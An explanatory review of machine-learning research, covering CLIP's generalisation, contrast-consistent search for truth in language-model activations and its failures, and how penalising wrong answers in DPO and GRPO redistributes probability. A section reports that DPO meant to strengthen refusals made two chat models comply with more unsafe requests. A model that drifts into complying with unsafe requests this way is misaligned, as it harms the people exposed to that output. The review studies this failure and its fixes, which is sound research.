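Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024), in *InfoNCE*, argue that earlier theorems assumed either that all latent factors vary equally between related images or that some don't vary at all. Trainers often crop images down to a few pixels, which fits neither assumption. Their modified loss, AnInfoNCE, allows each factor to vary by a different amount. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it recovered more of the information that the usual loss had discarded, but accuracy on later tasks fell.

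### CLIP and the sketches it may have seen

Captions can supply the names that the theorem leaves out. CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, learned by contrast to match 400 million images with their captions. It classifies a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picking the closest, which is called zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no training on the particular test. CLIP did far better than earlier models on sketches, paintings and other images unlike ordinary photographs, and many researchers took this as evidence that it could generalise to kinds of image it had not seen.

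However, a zero-shot test can include kinds of images the model saw in training. CLIP's training images came from the web, which contains plenty of sketches. The main experiments on this question tested familiar object categories in supposedly unfamiliar styles, so they don't show how CLIP would handle a category missing from its training data.

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) compared LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, with ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of sketches showing the same kinds of object as ImageNet. About 3.1% of the sketches had near duplicates in LAION-400M, while 0.04% had them in ImageNet's training images. A CLIP model trained on the web images correctly classified up to 69% of the duplicated sketches, but only 35% of those without a similar counterpart.

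Unusual sketches may simply be harder to recognise, which could also explain that gap. The researchers therefore trained CLIP again from scratch without the web images most similar to the test sketches. Using an existing CLIP model to measure similarity, they found the closest image to each sketch in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every web image that was closer. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images and left a collection no more similar to the sketches than ImageNet is.

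Accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. The researchers would have expected about 14% from a model equally accurate on ordinary photographs, based on how models trained on ImageNet usually perform. A similar removal of near copies lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions, from 72.9% to 69.5%. Near copies therefore explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

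But the pruning could remove a sketch of a dog and leave thousands of sketches of cats. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) hand-labelled 19,000 web images and trained classifiers to tell photographs from renditions. They estimated that 12 to 22 million renditions, or 6.4% to 11.8% of the collection, remained after the earlier work pruned it against all six test sets.

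They then trained CLIP on 57 million images that their classifier had identified as photographs. This model did much worse on renditions, and they conclude that web-scale training only gives the illusion of generalising to a new style.

The two results are compatible. CLIP doesn't need a near copy of a test sketch, but much of its success depends on having seen other sketches. It may combine what it learned about dogs from photographs with what it learned about the style from sketches of other things. The 2023 paper didn't rule this out. That would be a real inference, though a smaller one than recognising objects in an entirely new style.

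### Searching for truth inside a model

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) also uses contrast. It investigates whether a language model distinguishes true statements from false ones internally, even when it outputs false text. Its method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses no labelled answers and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

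CCS turns each question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It runs a language model on both and records the activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing each statement. These activations differ partly because one statement ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To reduce this effect, CCS subtracts the average "Yes" activations from those of each "Yes" example, and does the same for "No".

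They then train a probe, a small formula that converts activations into a probability of truth. Call its output p⁺ for the "Yes" statement and p⁻ for the "No" statement. The loss for each question is:

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. A probe could achieve that by always answering 0.5, so the second term penalises a pair unless one of its probabilities is near zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 for both statements gives 0.25 and 0.9 for both gives 1.45. Training reduces this loss by adjusting only the probe.

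Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten data sets, on topics such as film reviews, story endings and common sense. They left one model out of the averages because it had trained on nine of the ten data sets. For the other five, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, while the models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one reply, were right 67.2% of the time. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%, so the activations held considerably more information than CCS extracted.

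A probe trained on one task often worked on others. After training on Amazon product reviews, CCS averaged 71.8% accuracy across the data sets, which suggests that it learned something more general than a quirk of one data set.

The researchers also tried to mislead the models by putting incorrectly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of one model's own answers, UnifiedQA's, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS scored 82.1% before and 83.8% after. The model seems to have had better information inside it than in its answers. But the researchers note that correctly answered questions in the same position had a similar effect, so the unusual prompt may have lowered the model's accuracy without causing it to copy the errors.

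CCS's loss doesn't determine which side of the probe means "true", just as Zimmermann's theorem leaves the rotation undetermined. Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities against the correct answers and reported the higher accuracy, which can never be below 50%. They suggest that conjunctions could identify the "true" side without labels. If claims A and B fall on opposite sides, one of them is false, so "A and B" must be false, and the side where it lands is the "false" side. This works only if the probe separates true claims from false ones.

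### Why consistency does not single out truth

Burns and colleagues expected few other features of a model to satisfy the consistency requirement. But Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy it perfectly.

The proof constructs a probe from an arbitrary property, such as whether a question contains an even number of letters. The probe outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the number is even, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 when it is odd. In both cases the probabilities sum to one and the smaller is zero, so the loss is zero, the lowest value possible. The probe therefore minimizes the loss while indicating only whether the number of letters is even, which has nothing to do with the answers.

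With n questions, there are 2n statements and 2²ⁿ ways to mark them true or false. Requiring exactly one true statement per pair leaves 2ⁿ ways, one for every possible set of answers. The requirement therefore eliminates contradictions but provides no information about which answer to any question is correct.

A second theorem covers probes with probabilities between 0 and 1. For any set of questions, we can change a trained probe by replacing each of its two probabilities, p, with 1 − p. The changed probe gives the opposite answer to those questions, but its score stays the same under a symmetrical version of the loss, which Farquhar and colleagues used to correct a bias in the original.

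The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. The usual CCS probe is linear, so it can only detect properties that the model's activations already represent in a simple way. Training might still find truth in practice if truth were the most prominent of these properties.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this with Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter language model. They took prompts about film reviews and added "Banana" to a random half and "Shed" to the rest. CCS had been good at detecting whether a review was positive, but its accuracy on the altered prompts fell to 50%. In many of the 50 training runs, its answers instead matched the added word perfectly. Two other unsupervised methods also picked up the word.

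Another experiment added to each review a randomly chosen opinion from an invented expert, Alice. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. An instruction-tuned version of another model showed a similarly clear effect only when the prompt repeated her opinion emphatically.

In a subtler version, the prompt said that Alice disliked capitalism and always gave wrong answers about companies, but it did not state her answer to the final question. Almost half of the CCS runs predicted the wrong answer she would have given about companies, while the method stayed accurate on other topics. The runs differed only in the random numbers at the start of training. The other unsupervised methods mostly predicted the correct topic.

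Probes trained on correct labels worked well in all of these experiments, so the relevant information was still in the activations, but the contrastive signal had failed to single it out. Farquhar and colleagues add that a probe matching Alice's opinion could simply be detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matches the one at the end of the prompt, rather than tracking a belief.

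There is also evidence that the consistency term contributed little to the original results. Burns and colleagues tried a simpler method that subtracts the activations for "No" from those for "Yes" and finds the direction in which the differences vary most. It does not require probabilities to sum to one, yet it averaged 70.1% accuracy, about a point less than CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods agreed more often than their accuracies alone would predict. The paired statements and the prominence of truth in the original data sets probably account for most of what CCS achieved.

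### Replies to the criticism

Farquhar and colleagues doubt the defence that a model may contain only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could list them all and identify the right one. A model trained on internet text benefits from representing what many different people and groups believe, and each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. Further logical requirements might exclude "Banana" and "Shed", but wouldn't necessarily exclude beliefs that are consistent and false.

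Others have tried to remove the distracting features. Ordinary CCS subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation and does the same for "No", which removes much of the difference between the two words. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the next most prominent feature may not be knowledge either. Its method first groups similar pairs, then subtracts the averages within each group. If the groups were "Banana" and "Shed" prompts, this would remove much of the difference between the two groups. But the method addresses only distractions that form recognisable groups, and truth still has to be the most prominent feature left.

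Some more recent methods use the model's own predictions instead of probing its activations. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes internal coherence maximization, which looks for a set of labels that are logically consistent and predict one another well. In the version for large data sets, a pretrained model first labels every example, and a program repairs any contradictions. The program then divides the examples into groups, trains a copy of the model on the labels of all groups but one, and uses that copy to relabel the remaining group. This repeats for each group and over several rounds, so labels that don't fit the pattern of the others tend to change.

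*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) makes more use of the model's prior than CCS does. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours. If a model gives "cats are mammals" a probability of 0.9 and, after accepting that, gives "dogs are mammals" 0.95, their joint probability is 0.855. Accepting that cats are mammals but denying that dogs are has a joint probability of only 0.045. The search for coherent answers needs no labels, but the preference for some combinations over others comes from pretraining, so the paper calls the full process semi-supervised.

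In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) note that finetuning on labels from internal coherence maximization has matched finetuning on correct labels when training sets were small. But they argue that the usual tests are too favourable, because truth is often the most prominent feature, true and false examples are equally common, and every question has a definite answer.

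They built data sets without these advantages and tested a range of methods, including CCS, on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. One data set contained statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Depending on the prompt, the task was to judge either whether a statement was correct or which political side it favoured. Most methods picked up the political side regardless of the prompt, so they did well when that was the task and poorly when the task was to judge correctness.

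For the second problem, the researchers took a set of malicious and harmless computer commands and varied the harmless share from 50% to 100%. CCS assumes a balanced set, but someone looking for rare attacks would have mostly harmless commands to train on. For the third, they mixed solutions to maths problems with political value judgements. A good method would be confident about the maths and give the political claims intermediate scores. All the existing methods did significantly worse on the new data sets than on data without these problems.

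Canavan and colleagues also trained probes on an easy task, using labelled statements about which of two numbers was larger, and applied them to the harder tasks. They then tried combining this approach with unsupervised methods and, separately, pooling several unsupervised probes. Both sometimes helped, but neither solved the problems reliably. In Zimmermann's setting, a few labels can identify what each direction represents because the theorem guarantees that the encoder has already recovered the latents. Methods that use consistency to find truth have no such guarantee.

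Even a probe that has found truth may not keep tracking it. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that CCS usually beat chance when the model had no earlier conversation to read, but after a long conversation it usually did worse than chance on questions relevant to that conversation. The CCS loss can't be used to detect such a reversal, because if a probe's probabilities sum to one for every pair, reversing all its answers doesn't change the loss.

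## Where does probability go when a wrong answer is penalised?

CCS and its successors work without anyone marking answers as right or wrong. But a trainer can often check an answer, for instance against the solution to a maths problem, and lower its probability if it is wrong. The probability removed from that answer must go to other answers. A training step does not distribute it as logical elimination would, and can even make the right answer less likely.

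### The gradient of a penalised answer

Before a language model outputs probabilities, it computes a score called a logit for every token. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides by the total, so a token v with logit z_v has the probability:

p_v = exp(z_v) / (sum of exp(z) over all tokens)

Suppose the loss is simply p, the probability of a wrong token. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, derived what a training step does to the logits. Raising the wrong token's own logit would raise p at a rate of p(1 − p). Raising another token's logit enlarges the total in the denominator, which lowers p at a rate of p × p_v. Gradient descent moves each logit in the direction that reduces the loss:

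change in the wrong token's logit ∝ −p(1 − p)

change in any other token's logit ∝ +p × p_v

The other logits therefore rise in proportion to the probability each token already has. The table shows an example with four possible answers, each a single token. The step size is one, much larger than in real training, to make the changes visible.

| Answer | Before | Change in logit | After the penalty | After logical elimination |
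|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.41 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | +0.15 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.15 | +0.075 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.05 | +0.025 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Eliminating A doubles the probabilities of B, C and D. Penalising A raises B by 22%, C by 13% and D by only 8%, so it favours B, which was already the most likely of the three. If D is correct, the penalty barely helps, and D's share of the probability outside A falls from 10% to 9%. A fifth answer with a probability of one in a million would gain about 5%, so its probability would still be roughly one in a million.

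Penalties can still single out D if they cover every other answer, just as ruling out nine of ten possible answers identifies the tenth. The probabilities of A, B and C add up to one minus the probability of D, so a loss equal to their sum has the same gradient as a reward for D. In practice, trainers penalise only the wrong answers they have collected or that the model produces. Zhu and colleagues sampled eight responses per problem, a tiny fraction of the possible ones.

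Researchers disagree about whether the boost should follow current probability. Zhu and colleagues see this as an advantage, because it steers the model towards candidates that pretraining has made plausible. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from essentially the same formula and warns that the "rich get richer", leaving too little probability for valid but unlikely lines of reasoning.

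The example supports both views. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability, and here it rises from 1.65 to 1.72 bits because the leading answer has lost probability. Among B, C and D, it falls from 1.30 to 1.26 bits. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) proves that a penalty step of this kind never increases the entropy of the remaining answers, and that it leaves their proportions unchanged if they started equally likely. Logical elimination leaves those proportions unchanged whatever they were.

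When Zhu and colleagues trained their model only on penalties, its entropy stayed close to its original level, so the narrowing among the alternatives did not dominate. But *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) points out that an average over the whole vocabulary can hide what happens among the leading candidates.

### Penalising an answer that was already unlikely

With p as the loss, every change in the logits is multiplied by p, so the push fades as the wrong answer becomes rare. Many training methods lower the logarithm of p instead. Its gradient is the gradient of p divided by p, which gives:

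change in the wrong token's logit ∝ −(1 − p)

change in any other token's logit ∝ +p_v

The direction is the same, but the push is now strongest when the wrong answer is least likely. Suppose the wrong answer has a probability of 0.01 and three others have 0.60, 0.30 and 0.09. A step of size one takes the wrong answer to 0.002 and the others to 0.68, 0.25 and 0.06. The leading answer gained 0.08 while the wrong answer lost less than 0.01, so nearly all of the gain came from the two answers that were not penalised. With p itself as the loss, the same step would have changed each probability by at most 0.001.

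Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. They prove for a simple softmax classifier that the penalised answer always loses probability and that the most likely of the other answers always gains. Whether the remaining answers gain depends on the starting probabilities. If the wrong answer has probability p, then for a small step, another answer with probability p_v gains only if p_v + p(1 − p) is larger than the sum of the squared probabilities of all answers except the wrong one. In the first example, that sum is 0.115 and p(1 − p) alone is 0.25, so B, C and D all gain. In the second, the sum is 0.458 and p(1 − p) is about 0.01, so only an answer above 0.448 can gain.

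The effect is therefore worst when the model is already confident and would hardly ever give the penalised answer. Finetuned language models are often in this position, since pretraining leaves most tokens with very little probability. *SPS* (2026) extends the argument from single tokens to whole responses. If a penalised response was already extremely unlikely, nearly every other response loses probability too, and the most likely one gains.

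A different penalty can avoid this. In *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026), the push on a token's logit is proportional to p(1 − p)/(2 − p)², where p is the token's probability. The push is largest when p is two thirds and approaches zero as p nears 0 or 1. It therefore has little effect on tokens that are already unlikely or on those that are nearly certain, which tend to be determined by grammar.

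### Direct preference optimisation

A penalty on its own leaves the model's prior to decide which answer benefits. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also names an answer to favour. Each training example has a prompt, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. The method compares the model π with a reference model π_ref, usually a copy saved just before this stage of training, and uses the loss:

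−log σ( β log[π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)] )

Here σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant. The quantity in the outer brackets, called the margin, grows when the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's increases from its starting value.

In the earlier example, the ratio of "table salt" to "salt water" doubled while both became less likely. With β = 1, this raises the margin from 0 to log 2 and lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.41. The combined probability of all other answers grows from 0.70 to 0.95, but the loss contains no term for them.

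The preferred answer can lose probability only because a model's logits don't move independently. If each answer were one token and every logit could move freely, the effects of the reward and the penalty on all other tokens would cancel. Training would then raise the preferred token's logit, lower the rejected token's by the same amount, and leave the others unchanged. In the four-answer example, preferring B over A with a step of size one and β = 1 would take B from 0.30 to 0.50 and A from 0.50 to 0.30, with C and D almost unchanged.

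### Training "No" over "Never"

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term likelihood displacement for cases where the preference loss goes down but the preferred answers become less probable. The paper calls this benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse, for example because they mean the opposite.

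Earlier researchers had blamed displacement on limited model capacity, long answers or large sets of examples. Razin and colleagues removed most of these complications by training on a single prompt with one-token answers. The model had to say whether it agreed with a statement in the prompt. They first finetuned three models on the preferred replies, then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

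| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" after a space; "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Other forms of "no"; "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
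| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other forms of "sure"; "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the probability went to variants of the preferred word, such as "yes" without a capital letter, which makes little practical difference. When they had similar meanings, it often went to a word with the opposite meaning. For example, training a model to say "No" rather than "Never" made "Yes" more likely. The results were similar without the initial finetuning and with another preference loss.

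This happens because of how a model computes its logits. The model summarises the text so far in a list of numbers, the hidden embedding, and has a fixed-length vector for each token, called the token's unembedding. A token's logit is the dot product of the two. Changing the hidden embedding to favour one token therefore also changes the logits of every token whose unembedding points in a related direction.

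DPO pushes the hidden embedding along the difference between the preferred and rejected unembeddings. Suppose "No" is preferred to "Never", and their unembeddings differ only along one direction, a scale of negativity on which "Yes" is at −1, "No" at 1 and "Never" at 2. The difference is 1 − 2 = −1, so training moves the hidden embedding towards "Yes". A move of one unit changes the logit of "Yes" by +1, "No" by −1 and "Never" by −2. If their probabilities started at 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05, they end at 0.46, 0.53 and 0.01. "No" goes from 17 to 46 times as likely as "Never", which lowers the loss, but only "Yes" has become more probable.

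Subtracting two similar vectors cancels what they share, which here is most of the negative meaning. Razin and colleagues found that the remaining difference often had a large component unrelated to the preferred token. Real training also adjusts the unembeddings, which pushes the preferred token's probability up. Razin and colleagues also prove that displacement grows with the dot product of the preferred and rejected unembeddings, and with how closely the unembeddings of other likely tokens align with the preferred unembedding minus the rejected one.

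The statement "No is better than Never" gives no logical support to "Yes". The model shifted probability towards "Yes" because of how it happened to represent the three words.

### Refusals that turned into compliance

Displacement can have the same effect on full sentences. Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more of the unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and a judge model classified each one as a refusal or not. A refusal always ranked above a non-refusal. If both responses were the same type, another model chose the better one.

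After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Rates on unseen requests fell by similar amounts. The training had no competing goal, such as helpfulness, that could explain the drop.

The models already refused most of these requests, so both responses were refusals in over 70% of the pairs. Such a pair shows which refusal is better but doesn't compare either refusal with complying. Probability moved from the preferred refusals to responses that complied, as it did in the example with "No" and "Never".

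To predict which pairs would cause displacement, the researchers derived the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. For each answer, they add up the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts its tokens, giving the vectors H⁺ for the preferred answer and H⁻ for the rejected one. The score is:

CHES = H⁺·H⁻ − H⁺·H⁺

A high score means the model represents the answers similarly. If H⁺ is (3, 1), a rejected answer with H⁻ = (3, 0) scores −1, while one with H⁻ = (0, 3) scores −7.

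The researchers tested the score by training models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public set of preference data. Preferred answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement. Displacement depends on how similar the two answers are in the model's internal representations, which is hard to judge from the text.

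Filtering the refusal data to the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores made DPO raise refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but beyond that the rates fell again. Adding an ordinary finetuning loss on the preferred answers also prevented the fall, though it raised refusals less than filtering did. Both fixes depend on data that favour refusal over compliance, since filtering keeps the clearer comparisons and the finetuning loss trains the model to imitate the preferred answers directly.

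Displacement is not always harmful. DPO has improved many models' ability to follow instructions, so Razin and colleagues infer that displacement is often benign in that setting. The damage was easy to detect with refusals because there are only two broad types of response, and one is clearly bad.

### Where longer answers lose probability

Near-identical pairs are common in preference data. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found a pair in UltraFeedback in which both the chosen and the rejected answer were "Female." In another, both answers said that Dan got a coke out of the cooler, and only the chosen one added that he was the protagonist. For 71.4% of the test pairs they examined, the gradients for the two answers pointed in broadly the same direction, so a step that made the rejected answer less likely would also make the chosen one less likely. Their remedy gives the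 rejected answer less weight in the loss, which makes the chosen answer more probable but generally narrows the margin between the two.

With longer answers, squeezing adds to the problem. The reward and the penalty can cancel at the first word where the answers differ, because the model predicts both versions of that word from the same text. After that, it predicts the rest of each answer from different text, so penalties on the rejected answer's words no longer have matching rewards. Ren and Sutherland argue that squeezing then dominates, especially if other models or people wrote the answers and the model being trained gives them low probability.

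They tested this by running DPO on small models from the Pythia and Qwen1.5 families and tracking the probability of many responses, including rephrasings of both answers and replies to other questions. Almost all of them became less likely. To find out where the probability had gone, they also tracked the model's most likely token at each position of the preferred answer. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. Ordinary finetuning raised the log-probability of the preferred answers themselves more slowly, from −130 to −90. The tokens that gained probability under DPO need not form a good answer. They suggest that this concentration could explain why some models start repeating phrases after preference training.

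Their remedy is to finetune the model on both the preferred and the rejected answers before DPO. This makes the rejected answer likely enough that the later penalty removes probability mainly from that answer. Before DPO, judges slightly preferred the usual method's responses. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the new method's responses 69% of the time and Claude 60%.

Later researchers have focused on rejected answers that are already unlikely. DPO takes smaller steps as the margin grows, but *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, argues that the steps often don't shrink enough for "easy negatives", answers the model would rarely give anyway. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces the redistribution in ordinary logistic regression, which suggests that it is not specific to language models. Its method weakens the penalty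 only when the rejected answer has become very improbable, because other rejected answers still carry useful information.

### Penalising the correct parts of a wrong answer

Training on a model's own responses should reduce squeezing, because a model usually samples responses to which it assigns fairly high probability. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method, works this way. The model writes several responses to a question, a program scores them, and training rewards those above the group's average and penalises those below it.

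Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, tested whether penalising wrong responses reduces the probability of correct ones, even when the correct ones are rewarded. They took maths questions to which a small model had given both right and wrong responses, made a single GRPO update for one question, and measured how the log-probability of its correct responses changed. They restored the original weights before moving to the next question. On many questions, the correct responses gained little or became less likely. When they removed the penalties and kept the rewards, the gains were usually much larger.

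On the affected questions, the wrong responses tended to be nearly right. Some went wrong only near the end, and others reached the correct answer but gave it in the wrong format. GRPO penalises every token of such a response equally, so it also penalises correct steps, including ones that appear in correct responses.

Models trained only on rewards scored slightly lower on average, and for some questions correct responses gained less probability without penalties than with them. Deng and colleagues instead reduce the penalty only on the tokens in wrong responses that most lower the probability of correct ones. They identify these tokens using the correct responses in each group. With this change, correct responses gained more probability in models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

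Sampling from the model doesn't entirely remove the squeezing problem either. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) analyses models that learn to use a search tool over several steps. Its theorem shows that penalties hold back correct responses most when the model gave the wrong response a low probability or represents it much like a correct one. Both can be true of a search agent, for example when it makes several sensible searches and then draws a conclusion it would rarely draw. The penalty for that conclusion then also falls on the searches that a correct answer would need.

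## Does training on wrong answers add abilities or bring out existing ones?

Penalising a wrong answer mostly raises the probability of other answers the model was already likely to give. Penalties should therefore be better at bringing out existing abilities than at adding new ones. To test this, researchers need to know what the model could do before training, even if only occasionally. The result may also depend on whether the trainer penalises the wrong answers, contrasts them with other answers or has the model imitate them.

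### Pass@k

A single attempt usually can't distinguish a model that solves a problem 1% of the time from one that never solves it. Pass@k is the fraction of problems for which at least one of k independent attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A problem with a 1% success rate therefore has a 1% chance of counting as solved under pass@1 and a 92% chance under pass@256.

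To estimate pass@k, researchers usually sample n attempts, where n is at least k, and count the correct ones, c. They then calculate the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n would include a correct one:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 correct attempts out of 256, the estimate of pass@16 is 0.12. When k equals n, the formula gives 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise, so one lucky attempt can decide the result.

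If training raises pass@1 but not pass@256, the model has probably become more reliable at problems it could already solve sometimes. A rise in pass@256 is a better sign of new ability, but it isn't conclusive. A problem that a model solves once in 10,000 attempts has only a 2.5% chance of being solved in 256, so training that makes the solution common would look as if it had added an ability the model already had. Pass@k also counts correct answers reached by bad reasoning. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard school competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 blind guesses would have a 23% chance of including the right one.

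### Training with penalties alone

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH collection. One copy received only penalties for its wrong responses, another only rewards for its correct ones, and a third received both through GRPO. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved. AMC23 is an easier competition than AIME.

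| Training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 | AMC23 pass@1 | AMC23 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Rewards only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Penalties only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |

On MATH, penalizing wrong answers alone raised pass@1 by 12.5 points and left pass@256 unchanged. The model could already solve nearly all the problems before this training, given enough attempts, so the gain looks like better use of existing ability. The unchanged pass@256 gives no evidence that the model learned to solve new problems, though it could have gained some and lost others.

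On AIME 2025, pass@256 rose from 46.7% to 53.3%, or from 14 to 16 of the 30 problems. The researchers drew exactly 256 responses per problem, so a single response could decide whether a problem counted as solved. A problem with a 0.3% success rate has about a 54% chance of counting as solved, and two tests of the same untrained model could easily differ by two problems. Scores for fewer attempts are steadier, and they rose too. Pass@64 went from 30.8% to 40.2%, and the trained model solved about as many problems in 128 attempts (46.0%) as the untrained one did in 256. The model probably did improve on AIME, but it could halve the number of attempts it needs without gaining a new ability.

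Training only on rewards concentrated probability on solutions the model had already found. It raised pass@1 on every test but lowered pass@256, so the model lost some solutions it used to find occasionally. Zhu and colleagues also tried giving rewards a tenth of the weight of penalties. The model trained this way matched the best pass@1 on MATH, 76.6%, and solved 17 problems (56.7%) on AIME 2025 at pass@256.

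Zhu and colleagues' clearest evidence that penalties bring out existing abilities comes from a second model, Qwen3-4B. It has a "thinking" mode, in which it writes out long reasoning before answering, and a non-thinking mode, which skips this step. In thinking mode, it already had a pass@1 of 94.5% on MATH. They trained it in non-thinking mode, where penalties alone brought pass@1 to 94.0%. GRPO did equally well (93.9%), while training only on rewards brought no improvement. Since the original weights already produced the higher score under a different prompt, the training mainly had to make that behaviour available in non-thinking mode.

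*Negative Self-Distillation* uses no correct answers in its training loss. The model attempts a problem, then writes an instruction that would make it reason badly, such as to act as a "careless reasoner". A frozen copy of the model scores each word of a new attempt with and without this instruction, and training penalises the words that the instruction makes more likely. Across seven maths tests, Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters gained an average of 2.3, 7.5 and 6.0 points respectively. The loss doesn't depend on whether an answer was right, so the gains must depend on knowledge the model has about good and careless reasoning. The main results use Qwen3's non-thinking mode, so they may also reflect habits carried over from the thinking mode.

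### Subtracting a model of wrong answers

Hamdan and Yuret found a much larger effect when they contrasted two models. Mistral-7B, an open model, answered 60% of the questions correctly on ARC, a test of school science. Finetuning it on 6,615 questions with correct answers raised this to 66%. They then finetuned a second copy, the negative head, on the same questions, each paired with one of its wrong options. Subtracting the negative head's log-probabilities from those of the copy trained on correct answers raised accuracy to 81%.

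The gain was abrupt. Doubling the wrong answers from 64 to 128, which took only eight more training steps, added nearly 15 points, whereas doubling the correct answers usually added less than one. The method worked almost as well when the researchers replaced the first copy with the original Mistral model. The finetuning then used no correct answers, although the evaluation program still put 25 correctly answered questions before each test question.

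Hamdan and Yuret attribute the gain to knowledge the model already had from pretraining, which was hidden because the model also gave probability to other plausible answers. The evidence is that the negative head, which never trained on a correct answer, made correct answers to the test questions less likely and wrong ones more likely.

The rival explanation is that the negative head learned what wrong options look like. The wrong options people write for tests may differ from the right one in length, wording or how closely they echo the question. A model could learn these differences from a hundred or so examples without knowing any science. This would also make correct answers less likely under the negative head, so the shift in probability fits both explanations. The concern is greater for HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a text, on which the method raised Mistral's accuracy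 from 83% to 96%. A language model wrote HellaSwag's wrong endings and people wrote the right ones, so the negative head may simply have learned to recognise machine-written text.

Two other versions of the ARC experiment help test this explanation. In one, the negative head trained on science questions paired with wrong options from other questions. These options have the same general style, so if style were the whole explanation, they should have worked as well as the original wrong options, but they helped less. In the other, the wrong answers were unrelated HellaSwag text, such as "is playing the piano". This text contained no science and didn't reflect the habits of ARC's question writers, but accuracy reached 70%, four points higher than with finetuning on correct answers alone.

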